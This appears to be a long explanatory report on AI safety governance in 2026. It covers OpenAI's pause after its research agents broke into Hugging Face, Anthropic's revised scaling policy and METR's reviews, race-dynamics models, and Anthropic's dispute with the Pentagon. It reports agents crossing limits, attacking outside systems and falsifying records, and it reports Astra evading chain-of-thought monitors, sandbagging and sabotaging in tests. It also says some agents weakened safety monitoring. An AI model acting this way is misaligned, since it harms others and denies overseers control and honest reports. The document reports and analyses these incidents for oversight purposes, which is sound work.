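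Critics had called for outside checks before METR published. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, said that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a developer is sincere about pausing or about safety in general, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Verge. eWEEK also warned that OpenAI's account of its safeguards was self-reported. METR's work provides an outside check on the agents' behaviour but did not cover the safeguards. OpenAI has since agreed to give outside assessors an ongoing role inside the company.

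The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said researchers had long expected control to fail when an agent has a goal its developers did not intend, is able to pursue it, and works somewhere that does not prevent it from doing so. He said all three conditions had occurred together in this case, outside the laboratory.

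The panel judged that stopping these agents does not show that people can reliably control today's agents, let alone more capable ones. It is most concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Safeguards designed now might then fail against agents that understand and plan around them. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not take the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will remain controllable.

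METR's findings support much of this, since agents did recognise limits, cross them and falsify records. It is less clear whether they had "goals of their own", because they were still pursuing a test score, however destructively. OpenAI's staff also stopped the agents fairly quickly once they tried, which suggests a less alarming reading than the panel's. The panel would answer that the next group of agents may be better at hiding. Another panel member, Qinghua Lu, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards in aviation and medicine as a starting point, but warned that these may not be enough.

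### The pause and its price

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success) on its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

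OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its *Preparedness Framework*. This published policy sets out which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A model at the Critical level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

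That rule did nothing to prevent the breach because the weaker research model that led the attack had not triggered it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. In August OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework to coordinate safeguards across training and release. An internal group oversees the framework and makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee supervises the leaders.

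Monitoring now covers every test and reinforcement learning run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it covers all use of tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to larger models, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

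An hour would have been fast enough in July, because the agents' main communication channel took a few hours to attract its first 50 participants and the attack on Hugging Face began more than two days later. Under the new rule, staff should also stop a run unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is working towards systems that shut down the worst cases automatically, which would protect against a slow or mistaken human response but leave people less involved in the decision.

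OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks. At that rate, a company with a fixed number of chips would use about 17% of the computing for those models on monitoring, and a rival that skipped monitoring could do about a fifth more work with the same chips.

Experts told Forlini that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the attack. OpenAI also moved staff to security and alignment, rebuilt its research systems and accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

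### Restarting the run and releasing Astra

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing that it was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, although some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It gives no measurable threshold for restarting. eWEEK had suggested watching for one, since it would show whether the pause depended on evidence or only on the company's judgement.

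GPT-6 Astra went on sale on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI first thought that it might be Critical. OpenAI offered the model widely but at first restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, planning to give more defenders access later. It monitors all of Astra's tool use, for both customers and staff, and the monitor can stop an action. In ChatGPT or the coding agent Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. In software that customers connect directly to the model, the task stops.

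Customers bear some of the burden of control. OpenAI warned that the checks would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including long tasks unrelated to security. It also acknowledged that the limits would hinder some agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI supported the release with tests modelled partly on the July incident. Researchers gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems. Without its product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, and the next failure may take a different form. Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but a research model from the same family, with different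 later training, was involved in the separate activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses a weakness in the main safeguard. Astra controls what it writes in its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI stresses that Astra was following instructions in these tests and that it breaks fewer rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misconduct about half as often as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that drop could be because the monitors missed more, so the two findings are hard to interpret separately.

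On 29 September OpenAI pulled a new model after security worries. Hale (2026) expected a delay to GPT-6.1 (*OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). In October OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra meant to keep security research within its authorised scope (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

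### Whether competition contributed

OpenAI does not list commercial pressure among the causes. Its accounts describe several decisions that made the breach possible: the company trained a model for persistence, left the tests unmonitored, allowed the run to continue on 27 June, and resumed testing two days after opening the July security incident. The accounts do not show that anyone made these decisions because of a rival.

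Any role for competition is therefore an inference, and it is more convincing for some decisions than others. Customers want agents that keep working unattended, so developers have a commercial reason to train for the persistence that OpenAI names as a cause. The cost of monitoring may also help explain why OpenAI didn't monitor these tests. But stopping one test in June would probably have cost OpenAI little. Staff had checked the test environment beforehand, and their misplaced trust in it, along with poor communication between teams, explains the decision to let the test continue at least as well as competition does.

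Competition is more clearly relevant to the slowdown. Hobbhahn said that everyone in the AI race has an incentive to work at breakneck speed, and that slowing voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". OpenAI was already under pressure. ThePrint reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against roughly $40 billion for OpenAI, and that investors expected Anthropic to list on the stock market first. Anthropic did not match the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one. Yet Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed that their models broke into other organisations during security tests.

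OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing, which made some people suspicious of its motives. eWEEK thought the prospect would normally push a company to speed up. It could also give a company reason to look responsible, or to advertise a model as almost too powerful to release. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins had already dismissed the July disclosure as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He was criticising the publicity, not alleging a plan to influence investors. The suspicion about the listing rests mainly on timing.

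TechSpot instead raised political pressure as a possible reason for the slowdown, because Senator Bernie Sanders had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding action. Sanders publicised the threat on 10 August. On the same day, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) already reported OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra. The letter probably didn't cause the slowdown, though it may have affected how OpenAI presented it.

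OpenAI said it slowed training because its models were advancing faster than its safeguards. It told reporters that the new measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. This explanation is credible up to a point, since OpenAI gave up training time and computing power it could have used to compete with its rivals. But it continued most research and product work, and it chose the length of the pause and the conditions for ending it.

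The law was an uncertain deterrent for OpenAI. Hutchins noted that hacking offences generally require someone to break in knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack anyone.

Adam Gleave, who heads the safety organisation FAR.AI, thought the new measures would probably be enough for current agents if OpenAI carried them out well, but questioned whether they would keep up with later ones. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a policy organisation, warned that if OpenAI kept slowing down while its rivals did not, it might be "replaced by Anthropic". He wanted any pause to cover the whole industry. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for tools to coordinate slowdowns between companies and countries. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had called for the same in an open letter.

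## Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

OpenAI slowed its training only after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it chose the terms of the slowdown itself. Anthropic had tried to set such terms in advance. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which it promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, mainly because it thought stopping while others continued could leave the world less safe.

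### The 2023 promise

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. Anthropic named dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promised stricter safeguards for any model that had them. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, while ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic had to pause training or hold back the release. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

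Anthropic hoped that the policy would put pressure on its own staff, because a team that wanted to launch a model would first have to finish the safeguards. It also hoped that rivals would copy the policy, and that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Anthropic (2026) found that the first two hopes had largely come true. The company had built classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and had put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

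The pledge always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. A footnote added in 2024 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

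### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains no general commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. It separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for all frontier developers. Anthropic hopes to advance those recommendations through example, research and lobbying, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

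The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal or misuse it, that no insider, including the chief executive, could get around the controls, and that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and try to break its own safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

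Anthropic publishes its goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap but stresses that they aren't hard commitments. It has met some of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months before the target date. The goal was to match or beat the outsiders it pays to look for such weaknesses. This suggests the roadmap puts some pressure on staff, though Anthropic both sets the goals and grades the results.

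Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are, how well the safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' systems would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must approve it too.

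Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports, but version 3.0 requires a full review only for reports that both cover "highly capable" models and omit information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model counts as highly capable if it could dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must be free to publish criticism.

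### The commitments about competitors

In an appendix on how it will respond to other developers, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It must then delay until it matches their level of protection.

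If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

Most of the time, neither condition for a delay is likely to hold. Frontier developers tend to be close in capability, so clear evidence of a lasting lead is rare, and Anthropic has no duty to match its careful competitors if even one other is careless. Anthropic calls these commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects to often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

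Later versions changed the policy without restoring the pledge to pause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. A May update redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed in July and was still current on 2 December. It reduced the group entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The appendix now says that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this does not commit the company to pause.

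### Anthropic's reasons, and the charge of a broken promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so crossing a threshold was unlikely to prompt governments to act. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the later requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

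Anthropic's underlying argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise, and they have a good case. A promise to pause matters only when safeguards have fallen behind and keeping the promise would mean losing ground to rivals, and Anthropic dropped it as that moment approached. People may have relied on the promise when they joined the company, invested in it, or argued against regulation on the grounds that developers were already restraining themselves. Rivals were always going to compete, so their competition was hardly an unforeseen change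 of circumstances.

In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, and it changed the text openly before the policy had required it to pause. It considered keeping the promise on paper and defining the later safety levels so weakly that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose. Readers of version 3.0 at least know that they can't count on a pause.

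A pause by one leading developer might not be futile, because it could persuade governments that the danger is real, as Anthropic had once hoped its thresholds would. Anthropic offers no evidence that such a pause would fail, and it earns money by continuing development. OpenAI's partial pause in August gives some evidence on each side. Anthropic didn't match it at the time, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that by late September both companies had reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Both had just had a series of incidents with their own models, so Anthropic's slowdown may not have been a response to OpenAI's.

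OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already had a clause about rivals before Anthropic's rewrite. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

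OpenAI can therefore lower its standard when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's appendix can raise Anthropic's standard when a rival is careful. This difference matters less in practice because Anthropic's policy no longer has a general duty to delay that a rival's carelessness could weaken. OpenAI's last condition also requires only that its safeguards be better than those of the least careful developer. If that developer's safeguards are very weak, slightly better ones would satisfy the condition, though OpenAI would still have to show that the overall risk had not grown.

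### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formally modeled this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the world avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level, regardless of the precautions the other teams took.

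How far the teams cut safety depends on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call enmity, e. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with e = 0 is just as happy for a rival to win safely, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. It can also overtake, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is greater than Δ/e. To stay in front, the leader therefore chooses

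s = Δ / e

or full safety, if that figure exceeds 1. With a lead of 0.2 and the greatest enmity, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster drops to 60%. At 0.2 or below, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best team leads by an average of a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. At the greatest enmity, going from two teams to five raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

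Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster. If the two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% rather than 67%. Teams have a reason to cut safety almost to nothing when they know they are nearly equal, but without any knowledge of capability they keep more of it because they can't tell whether a cut would change the result.

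Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead fits this model well, since a large lead lets a developer spend time on safety with less risk of losing, and the promise lapses as the lead shrinks. But the model exaggerates some of the pressure by assuming a single race with one winner, in which any added safety slows a developer down. Real developers sell competing products for years, and a safeguard such as Claude Code's auto mode can make a product faster to use. The model also considers what developers know about their rivals' capabilities, but knowing that a rival has good safeguards may have the opposite effect, as a simpler example shows.

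### Two firms choosing between caution and speed

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100, which a disaster would destroy. The market has a 95% chance of surviving if both firms are cautious, 80% if one rushes and 70% if both do. The firms split the market equally unless only one rushes, in which case that firm gets 80%. If both are cautious, each can expect to earn 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. The table gives one firm's expected earnings in each case.

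| | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 47.5 | 16 |
| Firm is fast | 64 | 35 |

A firm gains 16.5 by hurrying if its rival is cautious (64 − 47.5) and 19 if its rival is fast (35 − 16). Each firm will therefore hurry whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 35 instead of the 47.5 they would have had if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither firm is reckless or badly informed.

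Any penalty on speed above 19 makes caution the better choice, whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 20, for example, a fast firm earns 44 against a cautious rival, but would earn 47.5 by being cautious. Against a fast rival, it earns 15, but would earn 16 by being cautious.

When the penalty is between 16.5 and 19, each firm does best by copying the other. At 18, for example, a cautious firm does better than a fast one by 1.5 if its rival is cautious, and worse by 1 if its rival is fast. Caution is then the better choice if the firm thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to be cautious too. In this range, trustworthy information about a rival's safeguards would help, and a commitment like Anthropic's to match competitors that can prove they are careful could lead both firms to choose caution. With no penalty, a firm that keeps such a promise gives up 16.5 voluntarily.

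The penalty must also apply to both firms. If only one of them faces it, that firm slows down and earns 16 while its rival earns 64, which is the position Anthropic wanted to avoid. Yet in this example, slowing down alone still lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 20%. Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if having a careful company at the frontier makes everyone safer by enough to cancel that benefit. The company's safety research and influence on policy might do so, but Anthropic's own policy includes no estimate of how much safety they add.

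### Changing the payoffs

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield answer the gloomier readings of such models by arguing that the payoffs aren't fixed. Courts can make a firm pay for the damage it causes, a bad reputation can drive away customers and staff, and buyers may pay more for a product they trust. Cooperation becomes more likely as firms trust each other more, gain more from mutual caution, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, and lose more if everyone rushes. Each of the last four conditions corresponds to a number in the table.

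These pressures can add up, so no single measure has to be severe. If customers would pay a cautious firm an extra 10 and a regulator would fine a fast one 10, the combined difference of 20 makes caution the better choice.

Liability is harder to set at the right level, because a firm pays only if something goes wrong. Suppose a fast firm must pay damages after a disaster and a cautious firm pays nothing. If its rival is cautious, a fast firm faces a 20% chance of disaster, so the damages must exceed 82.5 to outweigh the firm's gain of 16.5 from moving fast. That is most of the value of the market, which the disaster would have destroyed. A firm with nothing left couldn't pay, so the threat of damages may not deter it. Requiring insurance beforehand would help, since the firm would pay for its risk while it still had money.

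Reputation and customer demand give companies little reason to maintain safeguards that outsiders can't see. Anthropic's old promise partly addressed this problem, because breaking it openly would damage the company's reputation. But Anthropic could rewrite the promise, so it could also decide when that damage was worth accepting. The measures that replaced the promise depend even more on outsiders being able to judge what Anthropic tells them.

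### What outside reviewers found

METR, the evaluation organisation that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has reviewed parts of both Risk Reports published so far. The February report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Much of Anthropic's case came from a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR thought the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

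In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that a gap in one of its classifier safeguards had gone unnoticed for eleven months, according to a blogger's reading of the 186-page document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Both admissions count in favour of the new system, because a company could easily have left them out. The gap also shows that a safeguard can lapse while a policy still requires it.

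METR examined the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to training meant to make the models trustworthy. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect it if the risk were higher. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also believed its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

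This is a serious criticism, because limited capability is the one protection that Anthropic is working to remove. As models improve, safety will depend more on the same safeguards. The review was fairly light. It was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But a reviewer who needs the company's permission to publish is still in a weaker position than the policy's compulsory reviews are meant to give reviewers. Compulsory review didn't apply in August, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed the document in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

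### How fast is twice as fast?

Anthropic's most important threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help more, AI could improve faster than people can test and correct it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

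Doubling the rate means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate means achieving that gain in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes and left the overall pace unchanged.

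In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. On the scale of Anthropic's example, that would be a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was literally true of that indicator, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

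In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On the same day METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence fits both a modest acceleration and one well past the threshold. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

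Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it may also be a safety reason, because teams in the race model take greater risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. The redactions mean the public has to trust METR's account of what it saw. Cotra had warned in September that companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, so talk of auditing them was premature.

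### Meeting the threshold

Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market when METR's findings appeared. It had already warned investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic amended the prospectus on 10 November to announce that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the amendment, it had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

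The two statements are compatible, because the threshold covers both expected and observed progress. It was more cautious to declare the threshold met before a model had clearly crossed it. The law may have encouraged candour, since a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be liable to them. That would be an example of the outside pressure Askell, Brundage and Hadfield describe, although the law here protects investors, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

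Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. That part covers the measures in Anthropic's own plan: security research, fuller records of its development work, systematic tests of its models, and Risk Reports with outside review. The stronger standard, which calls for a convincing argument that no state, insider or model will cause a catastrophe, remains a recommendation for the whole industry.

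The two commitments to delay probably don't apply either. They would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close to a similar model, or strong evidence that all such competitors had catastrophic risk under control. OpenAI and Google sell models that compete closely with Anthropic's, and OpenAI lost control of its agents in July. Anthropic now has to publish its reasons for going further, whereas the 2023 approach would have required it to show first that its safeguards were adequate.

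Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had meanwhile called for the industry to slow down and was proposing laws to make it do so. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted those calls with METR's finding that the company was speeding up. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, and its chair Max Tegmark criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Amodei's position is consistent with the two-firm example, in which a firm can sincerely want a penalty that applies to everyone and still hurry until it exists. It is also convenient for a company that would lose business by slowing down before its competitors.

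Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. It must have a full external review if it both covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the threshold and withholds important evidence from the public. Anthropic has so far tied the threshold to its expected progress and not to any released model, so it will have to decide whether that condition applies.

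## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who decides on autonomous weapons

Anthropic's contracts limit what customers may do with its models, separately from the safety policy that governs the company's own conduct. On 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of that policy took effect, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to remove the limits from the company's military contracts so that the Pentagon could use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and on 27 February the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products.

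### How the dispute began

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical way to enforce this ban, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and couldn't change the model or shut it down once the department had it.

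In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them and kept two. On 9 January Hegseth ordered that every departmental contract for AI services include permission for "any lawful use". At the February meeting he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept that term. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied Claude was essential to it.

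### What American policy requires

The department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review and approve most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

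Suppose a commander launches a drone to destroy radar vehicles in a particular valley during the next hour. She chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and the drone finds and attacks the vehicles by itself. The department could decide that she has exercised appropriate judgement, provided she understands the drone and testing has shown it works. With a human in the loop, the drone would have to send her a picture of each vehicle and wait for her approval before attacking.

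*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the department should stop talking about loops. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, uses the example of an unmanned "loyal wingman" aircraft that takes general orders from a nearby pilot and works out the details itself. Whether the pilot is "in the loop" depends on how much of the process one counts as the loop, and the phrase sets no minimum for what the pilot must know or do. DiNapoli wants the department to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for targeting, and thinks American practice already comes close to it in a disjointed way. Officials have stopped promising a human in every loop. In 2024 the department's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought that was possible for every autonomous decision. Nuclear weapons were an exception, because a White House framework that year prohibited agencies from using AI to remove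 the human from launch decisions.

The contract OpenAI signed with the department at the end of February 2026 cites the January 2023 version of the directive, so Hegseth's January order had not replaced it. The department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, and it can change its practice without rewriting the directive. During the conflict with Iran, the military said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, but the directive does not require them to.

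The disagreement had practical consequences because Anthropic's ban covered weapons that, in Amodei's words, "take humans out of the loop entirely", and the directive lets the department approve some of those weapons.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Amodei called partially autonomous weapons vital to defending democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. But he argued that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would lack the judgement of trained troops. He said he had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but that it had not accepted.

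Even a small error rate can make a weapon unacceptable when legitimate targets are rare. Suppose software examines 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them military, and classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would label 99 military vehicles and 99 civilian ones as targets, so half its targets would be civilian. The same problem affects any system that searches a large population for a few targets.

The government's lawyers inadvertently supported this argument. At a July hearing, they told the court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Huamani's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report. They meant that the department has to be able to trust its supplier, but a model it can't properly evaluate is also hard to approve for lethal use under a directive that demands rigorous testing.

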